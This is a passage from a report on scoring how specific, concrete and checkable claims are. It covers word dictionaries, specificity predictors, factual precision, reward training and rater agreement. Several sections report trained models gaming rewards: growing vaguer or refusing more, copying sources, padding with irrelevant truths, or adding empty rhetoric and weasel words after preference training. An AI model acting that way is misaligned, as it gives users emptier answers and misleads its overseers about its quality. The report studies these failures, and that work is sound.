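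The hardest cases are definitions that look like facts. "A truly committed employee never misses a deadline" could be a claim about behaviour or a definition of "truly committed". The evaluator might write down a committed employee missing a deadline as the falsifying observation. If the author would reply that this person was never truly committed, the sentence is only a definition and should be labelled as one. If the author identifies commitment independently, such as by years of service or a questionnaire, the claim is falsifiable and one missed deadline would refute it. When the text doesn't show which reading is meant, the evaluator should record both and leave the score blank.

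## Scoring how concrete a claim is

Psychologists usually measure concreteness, or how far a text refers to things a person could perceive, by averaging ratings of single words or by counting types of word. Software can apply both methods quickly to any amount of text. But they agree only weakly with human ratings of advice, and they score exact mathematics as vague. Applying a short checklist to each claim is probably better.

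### Word ratings and word types

*Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) provides the largest set of English concreteness ratings. More than 4,000 people rated words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), which produced averages for 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions such as "zebra crossing". The instructions defined a concrete word as one whose meaning people can experience through their senses or actions, such as "couch", which is easiest to explain by pointing to one. An abstract word, such as "justice", is easiest to explain with other words. To score a sentence, a program looks up each word and averages the ratings.

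The Linguistic Category Model looks at the type of word instead. Semin and Fiedler (1988), in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, designed it for sentences about people and their behaviour. A descriptive action verb names something with a fixed physical feature, as kissing always involves the mouth. An interpretive action verb such as "help" covers many actions that may have nothing physical in common. *Linguistic category model based on the work of Semin and Fiedler (1988)*, a one-page summary, gives an example for each level, shown here with the scores that later researchers used:

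| Type of word | Example | Score (higher is more abstract) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | A is punching B | 1 |
| Interpretive action verb | A is hurting B | 2 |
| State verb | A hates B | 3 |
| Adjective | A is aggressive | 4 |

Semin and Fiedler asked 80 students to rate short sentences such as "S visits someone" and "S is successful". The students found sentences with descriptive action verbs the easiest to verify and the least open to dispute. Sentences with state verbs or adjectives were the hardest to verify. However, the students thought adjectives revealed the most about the person, and descriptive action verbs the most about the situation. So a more abstract sentence can be more informative, depending on what the reader wants to know.

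### One sentence scored both ways

Yeomans (2021), in *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language*, includes a table of concreteness ratings for each word of "This example sentence has both concrete and abstract words." The table also lists scores from a later version of the Linguistic Category Model, which gives nouns a 5.

| Word | Dictionary rating (5 = most concrete) | Category score (5 = most abstract) |
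|---|---|---|
| This | 2.14 | Not counted |
| example | 3.03 | 5 (noun) |
| sentence | 3.57 | 5 (noun) |
| has | 2.18 | 3 (state verb) |
| both | 2.97 | Not counted |
| concrete | 4.59 | 4 (adjective) |
| and | 1.52 | Not counted |
| abstract | 1.45 | 4 (adjective) |
| words | 3.56 | 5 (noun) |
| **Average** | **25.01 / 9 = 2.78** | **26 / 6 = 4.33** |

The dictionary places the sentence near the middle of its scale, while the category model rates it as very abstract. Both scores have errors. "Concrete" probably gets 4.59 because raters were thinking of the building material. If the word had the same rating as "abstract", the sentence's average would fall to 2.43. The category model can't distinguish "concrete" from "abstract" because both are adjectives. It also scores every noun as more abstract than any verb, which makes some sense for nouns that classify people, such as "thief", but not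 for "couch".

The dictionary also contains no proper names, so "Caesar" and "Paris" have no rating. This matters for scoring claims because a name is one of the clearest ways to refer to a particular thing. Raters also relied mainly on sight and touch. "Deafening" got 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, even though people hear noise directly.

Many averages also hide disagreement among raters. Pollock (2017) found that, for nearly every word in the middle of the scale, the average does not reflect people's actual judgments. *Beyond concreteness* (Bolognesi, 2025) gives the example of "game", which can mean a physical activity or a strategic one. An average near 3 may come from some raters choosing 1 or 2 and others choosing 4 or 5.

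Fixed ratings also fail when a word is used figuratively, a problem that *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) examines in language models. If a writer calls a new tax "a noose around small firms", the dictionary still rates "noose" as a physical object, which makes the claim seem more concrete than it is. Rewriting the metaphor literally during decomposition removes this error.

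### How well the measures match human judgments

Yeomans collected nine studies with 4,608 participants to find out which measures work on real text. In six of them, people wrote advice or feedback, such as comments on a colleague's work or tips for a game. In the other three, they described things such as their working day or the meanings of emotion words. Most studies had human ratings of how specific or actionable each text was. In the rest, researchers randomly assigned people instructions meant to make their writing more or less concrete.

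The simplest measure did best on advice. The number of words in a text had a correlation of 0.54 with its concreteness, ranging from 0.23 for advice about living a happy life to 0.76 for workplace feedback. For descriptions, the correlation was only 0.01. Yeomans then adjusted for length and compared nine existing measures on what remained:

| Measure | What it uses | Advice | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
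| Brysbaert dictionary | Ratings of about 40,000 words | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| Extended MRC dictionary | Estimated ratings of 85,000 words | 0.117 | 0.163 |
| Original MRC dictionary | Older ratings of about 9,000 words | 0.076 | 0.286 |
| Category model, word types | Verbs, adjectives and nouns | −0.034 | 0.264 |
| Category model, syntax | 24 grammatical features | 0.002 | 0.181 |
| Verbal immediacy | "I", present tense, short words and others | −0.115 | 0.363 |
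| Larrimore index | Articles, prepositions and quantifiers | 0.047 | −0.114 |
| Pan index | Verbs, numbers, tense and others | −0.065 | −0.049 |
| DICTION | A commercial word list | 0.056 | 0.066 |

Even in its best result for advice, 0.155, the dictionary accounts for only about 2% of the variation in concreteness left after adjusting for length. Verbal immediacy, the best measure for descriptions, was the worst for advice. The category model also worked on descriptions, which are closer to its original purpose, but not on advice. These results are strong evidence against using a word-type count to score advice. They are weaker evidence about single claims, because texts in the advice studies averaged 20 to 38 words.

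A second set of texts came from seven online classes, in which 5,172 students wrote study plans. The students were randomly assigned to plan either the first week or the whole course. Two annotators rated whether each plan could be carried out without more detail and whether someone could objectively verify that it had been. They rated the two kinds of plan as equally specific, although psychologists often expect people to think more concretely about the near future. The Brysbaert dictionary's scores had a correlation of 0.438 with the annotators' ratings but only 0.047 with the assigned period, so the ratings and the period measured different kinds of "concreteness" even within one set of texts.

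### Training a model on one kind of text

Yeomans also trained a separate model for each kind of text. Each model predicted concreteness from two dictionary scores and counts of words and phrases up to three words long. To test a model on its own kind of text, Yeomans held out one study or class at a time and trained on the others.

| What the model predicted | Existing measure | Model trained on the same kind of text |
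|---|---|---|
| Concreteness of advice | 0.155 (Brysbaert) | 0.228 |
| Rated specificity of plans | 0.438 (Brysbaert) | 0.733 |
| First-week or whole-course plan | 0.047 (Brysbaert) | 0.339 |
| Concreteness of descriptions | 0.363 (immediacy) | 0.092 |

The 0.339 figure comes from the paper's results table. The text gives 0.228, which is the same as the figure for advice and looks like a copying error. Both are well above the dictionary's 0.047.

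The trained model was outperformed only on descriptions, perhaps because it had just 1,319 training texts from three studies. Scores from a model trained on advice had a correlation of −0.113 with the concreteness of descriptions, so an evaluator should test a model before using it on a different kind of text. In simulations with the advice and plan data, the benefit of more training examples tapered off after about 500. An evaluator with a large collection of similar texts could therefore rate a few hundred by hand and use a model trained on them to score the rest.

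### Why a brown rock scores well

The advice model is available in a free software package, and the package's guide, *doc2concrete* (2024), includes these examples:

| Advice | Score from the advice model |
|---|---|
| Act like a brown rock. | 0.35 |
| Be more concrete. | 0.32 |
| Be more abstract. | −0.01 |
| Act like a vague idea. | −0.18 |

The model scores "Act like a brown rock" slightly higher than "Be more concrete", probably because "brown" and "rock" are easy to picture. "Be more concrete" is thin advice, but a writer could try to follow it, while few people would know how to act like a brown rock. The model can't detect whether the rock is relevant to the advice, so a writer could raise the score of an empty sentence by adding objects and colours.

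The guide also includes a test of the package on 171 pieces of personal feedback. The advice model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, and the dictionary's have 0.15. But these texts appear to come from one of the nine studies used to train the model, so the 0.26 is probably too high.

### Predictors of sentence specificity

Computer scientists study a similar problem called "sentence specificity", which usually means the level of detail in a sentence. That definition combines what this report calls specificity with concreteness. As Ko, Durrett and Li (2018) recount in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, Annie Louis and Ani Nenkova introduced the task in 2011, using Wall Street Journal sentences labelled as general or specific. In 2015, Junyi Jessy Li and Nenkova released SpeciTeller, which was trained on additional news text and scores each sentence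 from 0 to 1.

SpeciTeller does not transfer well to other kinds of text. Ko and colleagues had people rate sentences from Twitter, Yelp reviews and movie reviews for specificity. On the Yelp and movie reviews, SpeciTeller's scores matched the human ranking less closely than a word count did. Ko and colleagues' own predictor, which adapts to a new source using unlabelled text from it, outperformed both methods on all three sources, with rank correlations of about 0.68 to 0.75.

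In *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026) ran SpeciTeller and a later version of Ko and colleagues' predictor on the same sentences. The two tools' scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 on Wikipedia but −0.07 on the manual for Ansible, a tool for managing computers. SpeciTeller's scores were also easy to influence. Adding a repeated "such as" clause and the string "02d 23h 58m 59s" to one sentence raised its score from 0.28 to 0.60. It is therefore unclear what these predictors measure in technical text.

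### Language models as raters

A language model can read the whole claim, so it could in principle tell whether "rock" refers to an actual rock or is only decoration. Most of the evidence concerns single words, though. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), people gave "bicycle" an average concreteness of 6.81 and "bid" 3.42. GPT-4o's ratings were further apart, at 7 and 2.96, while a small model's were nearly equal, at 4.73 and 4.50. Choosing a different model can therefore change the spread of the scores as well as their order.

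D'Antonio and colleagues had three people and four language models rate 80 whole sentences from software documentation on a five-point scale from very vague to very specific or highly concrete. The largest model did not consistently match the human ratings better than the smaller ones did. The people agreed only modestly with one another, with kappas between 0.07 and 0.49. Part of the problem may be that the scale covers detail in general, so each rater has to decide which details matter.

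### Why exact mathematics looks vague

Brysbaert and colleagues' instructions define an abstract word as one whose meaning depends on other words. Mathematicians deliberately define their terms with other words, because a verbal definition can be exact in a way that pointing at an example can't. "There is no largest prime number" refers to nothing a person could see or touch, but its meaning is precise, and it implies that no finite list contains every prime.

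A dictionary can also make mathematics look more concrete than it is. In algebra, a "field" is a system of numbers or similar objects in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Someone rating the word in isolation might well imagine a field of grass, and the score for "every finite integral domain is a field" would then depend partly on a rating of the wrong meaning.

Concreteness and specificity are also separate in ordinary language. Bolognesi points out that abstract categories have levels, just as concrete ones do. "Religion" narrows to "Christianity", "Protestantism" and then "Calvinism", as "animal" narrows to "dog" and then "beagle". Each step names a smaller category, but a person still can't point to Calvinism. A low concreteness score is therefore no reason to lower a claim's specificity score.

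### A checklist for claims

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by asking what a claim refers to. Every claim starts at 1 and gains a point for each of four kinds of detail it includes that someone could perceive or measure: a thing or person, an action or event, a time or place, and an amount. Words in brackets don't count.

| Claim | Thing or person | Action or event | Time or place | Amount | Score |
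|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar sneezed exactly three times on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. | Caesar | Sneezed | That morning | Three | 5 |
| The red ball on the kitchen table will roll off by noon or it will not. | Ball | Roll off | Noon | None | 4 |
| Asking one's manager in the first week of a new job which two results matter most by day 90 [leads to a better first review]. | Manager | Asking | First week | Two | 5 |
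| Strong relationships [at work] can often make a difference [to success in a new job]. | None | None | None | None | 1 |
| There is no largest prime number. | None | None | None | None | 1 |

The checklist is a proposal, so evaluators should test it on a sample before relying on it. Its main advantage is that raters must name the words that earned each point, so two raters who disagree can see why. It does not completely solve the rock problem, since "Act like a brown rock" still gets a point for the rock while "Be more concrete" gets none.

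Concreteness is most useful for advice, where claims often tie on the other two scores. The claim about asking one's manager and the claim "Seeking clarity about expectations early in a new job [leads to a better first review]" both score about 3 for specificity and 3 for checkability, for the same reasons. But on the concreteness checklist the first scores 5 and the second scores 1, and a new employee could learn exactly what to do only from the first.

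The concreteness score can also help identify vivid but empty sentences. The ball sentence, for example, gets 4 for concreteness but the lowest possible score for specificity. Concreteness adds much less for reports of particular events, since the names, dates and amounts that raise it usually raise specificity too. It should be left out for mathematics, because a low score reflects the subject, not the quality of the claim.

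## Combining claim scores and reading them beside accuracy

A text's overall score depends on how an evaluator combines the scores of its claims, and a poor rule can rate a repetitive or unintelligible text above a clear one. The table uses the 33-word job advice from earlier as an example. Each probability is how likely a typical reader would think the claim was before reading the advice. The probabilities are invented, and the last three columns use the five-point scales.

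| Claim | Probability (invented) | inf (bits) | Specificity | Checkability | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success comes from balancing confidence with humility. | 0.95 | 0.07 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong relationships can often make a difference. | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking one's manager which two results matter most leads to a better first review. | 0.60 | 0.74 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The three claims add up to 0.83 bits, or about 2.5 bits per 100 words (0.83 / 33 × 100). The third claim supplies 89% of the total, and the first 18 words supply only 11%.

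The total therefore depends mostly on the guessed probability of the third claim. At 0.80, the text would carry 1.2 bits per 100 words, and at 0.50 it would carry 3.3. That claim would supply more than three quarters of the content in both cases, so the conclusion that one sentence supplies most of the content is much safer than the figure of 2.5.

### Sum, mean, share or density

The next table applies four rules to the advice and to three variations. In the second column, the writer repeats the third sentence word for word, which makes the text 48 words long. The third column scores the same text but counts the repeated claim once. In the last column, the evaluator decides that the original's first sentence has no determinable meaning.

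| Rule | Original | Third sentence repeated | Repeat counted once | First sentence undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (bits) | 0.83 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Mean (bits per claim) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Share of claims above 0.5 bits | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Bits per 100 words | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The sum of claim scores never falls when a writer adds text, so it favours long answers. The mean favours short ones, because a single precise sentence can score higher than a full answer that also includes some minor but useful facts. The share of claims above a threshold ignores how far above it each claim is, but it suits the five-point ratings, because averaging those assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

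Bits per 100 words is probably the best main measure of emptiness, because it compares what readers learn with how much they have to read. A very short text can have high density but little content, so the evaluator should also report the total bits and the word count.

The word count should include text that makes no claims. A ten-word greeting at the start of the advice would leave the mean at 0.28 but lower the density from 2.5 to 1.9. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, discard greetings, headings and transitions before scoring a model's answers. This makes sense when measuring correctness, since a greeting can't be wrong, but a measure of emptiness would then miss padding.

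The denominator should also include the words of undefined claims. If nobody can say what would count as the right balance, the first sentence of the advice is undefined. Keeping its 11 words in the denominator lowers the density slightly, to 2.3, whereas dropping them would raise it to 3.4.

### Removing duplicates

Repeating the third sentence raises all four measures, even the density, because that sentence has more content per word than the rest. The evaluator can prevent this with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's relative information, by scoring only what each claim adds to the earlier ones:

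inf(a and b) = inf(a) + inf(b given a)

A word-for-word repetition then adds 0 bits. When two claims overlap, their order changes how much content each one gets, but not the total.

Estimating a conditional probability for every claim is laborious. Core uses a simpler rule and keeps only the most informative claim when one entails another. Ryu and colleagues' method also works for sentences that overlap without entailing each other. It starts with a list of points a good answer should cover, each worth one credit. If three sentences address the same point, each gets a third of the credit. A sentence that addresses several points can collect credit from all of them. A language model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

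### Keeping the three scores separate

Averaging specificity, checkability and concreteness can give very different claims the same score. "Paris has more than ten inhabitants" might score 1 for specificity, 5 for checkability and 4 for concreteness. "Energy is conserved in every process" might score 5, 4 and 1. Both average 3.3, although readers learn almost nothing from the first and the second is a fundamental law of physics.

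The Paris and energy claims have the same three scores in a different order, so any average that weights the scores equally will produce a tie. This includes the harmonic mean, which Ryu and colleagues use to combine their two scores. It stays low when either score is low, so a model can't make up for many errors by covering more points. Unequal weights could separate the claims, but they would have to change with the kind of text, since concreteness matters for advice and not for physics. Reporting the three scores side by side avoids this problem and shows a writer what to improve.

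### Why specificity needs an accuracy score

Suppose the Larkfield library opened in 1912 and a chatbot says that it opened on 3 May 1921. The false claim scores higher for specificity than the true one would, because it also gives the day and month. A writer could therefore raise a text's specificity by inventing dates and amounts, just as adding trivial claims can raise its factual precision. Reading the scores together helps catch these easy ways to inflate either one, because invented details lower factual precision and trivial claims lower specificity.

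Factual precision also counts every claim equally, which can hide errors in the claims that carry the most content. For example, a text might make nine true claims that are as safe as "it will rain this month", with 0.07 bits each, and one false claim with 3.32 bits. Its factual precision is 90%, but the true claims supply only about 17% of the content. An evaluator who has a weight for each claim can report both percentages.

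Researchers who want a single number often use F1 at K. As Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) define it in *Only Say What You Know*, it combines factual precision, P, with a capped count of supported claims, R:

P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

T is the number of claims in the answer, S is the number that the evidence supports, and K is the number of correct claims expected in an answer of that kind. If an answer has ten claims and the evidence supports eight of them, P is 0.8. With K = 20, R is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. With K = 10, both R and F1 are 0.8.

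K therefore has a large effect on the score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing K could move F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The paper also tested a model that wrote almost nothing in response to general instructions. Its factual precision was 0.101 when answers with no claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when they were left out. F1 at K would penalize such short answers, but it can't detect vague ones, because replacing "born on 8 May 1994" with "born in the 1990s" leaves S and T unchanged.

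### How people weigh precision against accuracy

People who receive estimates also care about both qualities. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. One question, which they describe again in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants learned that the answer was 159, then chose between "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the right answer.

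The midpoints of the two estimates miss the truth by similar amounts, 14 and 16, so the choice was mainly about width. Yaniv and Foster compare an estimate's error with the precision it claims:

normalized error = |t − m| / g

Here t is the true answer, m is the estimate's midpoint and g is its width. The narrow estimate has a normalized error of 1.4, and the wide one has 0.06. In their model, widening an estimate reduces its normalized error but makes it less informative, and people add up the two considerations. The model also penalizes false precision. For example, "120–140" and "130–132" miss a true answer of 159 by about the same distance, but their normalized errors are about 1.5 and 14.

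Speakers seem to make a similar trade-off. In the 1997 experiments, people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges. One group chose how precise to be, for example by naming a decade or a century, and 55% of its ranges contained the truth. Another group had to give ranges they were 95% sure of, but only 43% contained the truth. Those ranges would typically have needed to be 17 times as wide for 95% of them to contain it.

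Overconfidence is one explanation. Yaniv and Foster suggest another, that listeners notice immediately whether an estimate is informative but often learn only later whether it is accurate. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found evidence of this pressure to be informative in people who knew little about a topic. These people often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, but could avoid doing so when allowed to answer "don't know".

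These findings support reporting accuracy and specificity together, but they don't justify crediting every precise error. Participants preferred "140–150" when they knew it was close. Errors in many ordinary claims, such as who signed an agreement, can't be measured by how close they are to the truth.

### Choosing a level of precision for each claim

A model can also make a claim less specific when it is unsure. Conformal Linguistic Calibration does this by sampling 100 answers and grouping those with the same meaning. It takes the most common group and then adds others, starting with the closest in meaning. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was more frequent. A language model then writes a claim that covers the chosen groups and excludes the rest.

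Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover. They test which settings keep the error rate below a chosen limit, then apply those settings to new questions. On two question sets, accuracy rose as the claims became broader and stayed within the range the method guaranteed. The guarantee covers the average over similar questions, so an individual claim can still be wrong.

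Jiang and colleagues report that a small model using the method was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which GPT-4o had scored 38.2%. However, they changed the grading so that it did not penalize vague but correct answers. Without a specificity score, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from leaving out useful detail.

They also trained a model to rewrite single claims for different levels of confidence. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at each level shown, but reduced "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994". Dropping the day and month removes about 8.5 bits if every day of the year is equally likely. At a higher level, the model wrote that Díaz was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives almost no information about the date.

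### Measuring what an edit keeps

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explicitly track lost detail. Their method, compositional selective specificity, splits a draft into claims and writes a coarser version of each. For example, if the evidence supports Geneva as the place an agreement was signed but not the year given, the coarser version leaves out the year. The method keeps the original claim if its estimated support is above one threshold, uses the coarser version if that version's estimated support is above another, and otherwise omits the claim.

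Original claims have a weight of 1, coarse versions 0.6 and omitted claims 0. From these weights come four measures:

- **Support precision** is the share of the remaining claims that the evidence supports.
- **Specificity retention** is the average weight over all the draft's claims, whether or not the evidence supports them.
- **Supported specificity** is the same average, but unsupported claims count as zero.
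- **Overcommitment-aware utility** is supported specificity minus a penalty of 1 for each unsupported claim that remains, divided by the number of claims in the draft.

Suppose a draft has ten claims. The program keeps eight unchanged, replaces one with a supported coarse version, and omits one. One of the eight unchanged claims is unsupported. Support precision is 8/9 = 0.89, specificity retention is 8.6/10 = 0.86, and supported specificity is 7.6/10 = 0.76. Utility is 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66.

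The main test used 2,280 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts, which contained 11,705 claims.

| Treatment of the draft | Claims left | Support precision | Specificity retention | Supported specificity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.846 |
| Keep or reject whole answers | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.618 | 0.607 |
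| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| Coarse versions, preset thresholds | 10,948 | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Coarse versions, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.913 |

The preset thresholds gave the highest precision but removed too much detail. Huang and colleagues calibrated them on separate prompts. They chose the pair of thresholds with the highest utility among those that kept the estimated share of unsupported claims safely below 10%. The calibrated thresholds raised support precision from 0.923 to 0.987 and kept 0.938 of the specificity.

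Most of that improvement came from deleting claims. The counts and weights imply that the calibrated version made only about 260 claims coarser, or 2% of the total, and omitted 620. Simple deletion did nearly as well. Making claims coarser may help more with drafts that contain more errors, since the evidence already supported 92% of the claims in these drafts.

The weight of 0.6 is also arbitrary. "Born in 1994" and "born on an uncommon birthdate" would both get 0.6 as replacements for a full date. Retention compares an edited text with its own draft, so an unedited draft made entirely of supported platitudes would score 1 on all four measures. Comparing different writers requires weights that measure how much each claim rules out, such as those in Core or Selective Abstraction.

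Huang and colleagues acknowledge that weak systems could appear trustworthy by being vague, so they recommend reporting support precision, retained specificity and supported specificity together.

### Training a model to be accurate

Such scores strongly affect a model's behavior when developers use them in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce more answers that earn a high reward. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards. One was for answers with no unsupported sentences, and another was for covering the points on a checklist written for each question.

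| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Accuracy only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Accuracy, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only accuracy nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers made fewer claims and left out more of what the questions required. The effect was stronger in a second model, whose answers shrank from 19.4 claims to 8.6.

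Training a model for accuracy can also make its remaining claims vaguer. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two people rated the detail in 100 biographies from a model trained to be more factual. The biographies still contained some details but were vaguer overall than the baseline model's, a difference that counting claims would not have revealed.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found a third response to an accuracy reward. They gave a model source passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of words copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. A penalty for moving too far from the original model stopped the extra copying, but the share of vacuous sentences then rose from 21.5% to 28.5%, and the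 model's refusal rate more than doubled.

### Training a model to give more detail

Rewarding coverage instead more than doubled the number of claims in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and cut the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%. Part of that fall is due to length, because an answer with 36 claims has more chances to include an error than one with 16. The share of individual claims that were supported changed much less during training. Still, readers would probably see more false details in the longer answers.

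Ryu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that accuracy itself can fall. When they rewarded a model only for covering required points on medical questions, its answers became longer, less accurate and more repetitive. Judged by an LLM, these answers had a win rate of 10.6% against the original model's. Adding a reward for sentences that were both necessary and correct raised the win rate to 68.0%, with similar coverage and much shorter answers.

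A reward can also count only supported details, but then a model may add true statements that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this reward:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × win

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. The last term is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. Changing λ and μ shows what each term does. The win rates below compare the trained model with the original.

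| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The precision reward did not reduce the number of supported claims here, perhaps because adding 1 to T slightly favours longer answers. Adding the detail term improved both precision and the claim count but produced the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes said it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration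 law.

Amatya and colleagues later compared five methods of factuality training, including this one, on a single model. None produced a substantial improvement, though some runs were much shorter than the originals. The reward in Chen and colleagues' method still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims.

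Pham and colleagues get closer to rewarding specificity. Their program has a checking model judge each sentence from the question alone, without the source passages. If the checker accepts the sentence, as it might accept "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, the sentence gets no reward. Copied and unsupported sentences get none either. In one model, training on this reward lowered the average share of vacuous sentences from 27.9% to 13.3% and raised the number of supported sentences in the model's own words from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. When the reward left out the test for vacuous sentences, their share was 19.1%.

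This test is all or nothing, so a sentence that adds barely any information beyond the question can get the same reward as a precise one. A reward based on supported bits would distinguish them, but it would also reward the model for exploiting errors in the probability estimates. For example, if the estimator gives a likely claim a low probability because it is phrased unusually, the model could get a higher reward by writing strangely.

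## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

Before relying on the scores, an evaluator should check that people who rate the same claims separately give them similar scores, and that an LLM judge agrees with those people about as well as they agree with each other. The score should fall when someone deliberately makes a claim vaguer, and should stay the same when someone changes only its length or style. If a writer can raise the score just by using unusual phrasing, it is measuring something other than content. A judge can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, it might agree closely with people on ordinary text but give extra points for every number, relevant or not.

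### Kappa and alpha

The formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw agreement between two raters for chance, is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

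α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected after randomly shuffling all the ratings among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On a five-point scale, it can also treat a 1 and a 4 as a larger disagreement than a 3 and a 4. Both measures are negative when raters agree less than they would by chance.

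The table shows two invented samples. In each, two raters label 100 claims as vague or specific, and each rater says "vague" in half of the disagreements.

| Sample | Both say vague | Disagree | Both say specific | Raw agreement | Chance level | κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the claims are vague | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Most claims are vague | 78 | 20 | 2 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

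Raw agreement is 80% in both samples. But when each rater calls 88% of the claims vague, labelling claims at random at that rate would produce almost as much agreement. The sample contains too few specific claims to show whether the raters can recognize one, so the low kappa doesn't prove that they are careless. An evaluator should therefore include many specific claims and many vague ones.

### How well people and a judge agree about empty text

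The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for four forms of it in chatbot answers. Two of them are close to what the specificity and checkability scores measure. Empty rhetoric is fluent text that seems persuasive but has no substance, such as a sales pitch for a car that "combines style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are ambiguous phrases that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say". The other two are unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

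An LLM judge, o3-mini, labelled each answer for each of the four forms. To test the judge, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people and took 30 answers from their own benchmark, BullshitEval. Each person read one answer and decided whether it contained one particular form, which gave ten human labels for each pairing of answer and form.

| Form | Alpha among people | Judge and human majority: kappa | Judge and human majority: raw agreement |
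|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70.0% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70.0% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90.0% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83.3% |

People barely agreed with one another. This may be partly because each person saw only one answer, so nobody could compare answers and settle on a standard.

The result for weasel words resembles the one for the mostly vague sample above. The judge matched the majority on 25 of the 30 answers, but the kappa of 0.21 implies that assigning the same labels at random would have produced about 24 matches. Liang and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how common weasel words were, not to real disagreement. If they are right, these 30 answers still can't show whether the judge recognizes weasel words. The judge's instructions list "some" and "might" as warning signs, although honest writers need those words too.

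A further 300 people read the judge's labels and reasoning, then said whether they agreed. Individuals agreed 96% of the time for empty rhetoric and 90% for weasel words, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced these people. The result shows that people find the judge's explanations acceptable, but not that they would have reached the same verdicts themselves.

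Liang and colleagues also used the judge to study training on human preferences, which teaches a model to write answers that people rate highly. In a simulated online shop, this training raised the frequency of empty rhetoric by 39.8% and of weasel words by 26.8%, while user satisfaction rose. On BullshitEval, the increases were 9.4% and 9.9%. Some of the judge's errors should cancel out because it scored the answers both before and after training. The evidence is still weaker for weasel words than for empty rhetoric, because the judge had barely beaten chance on weasel words.

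### Why agreement with a majority can mislead

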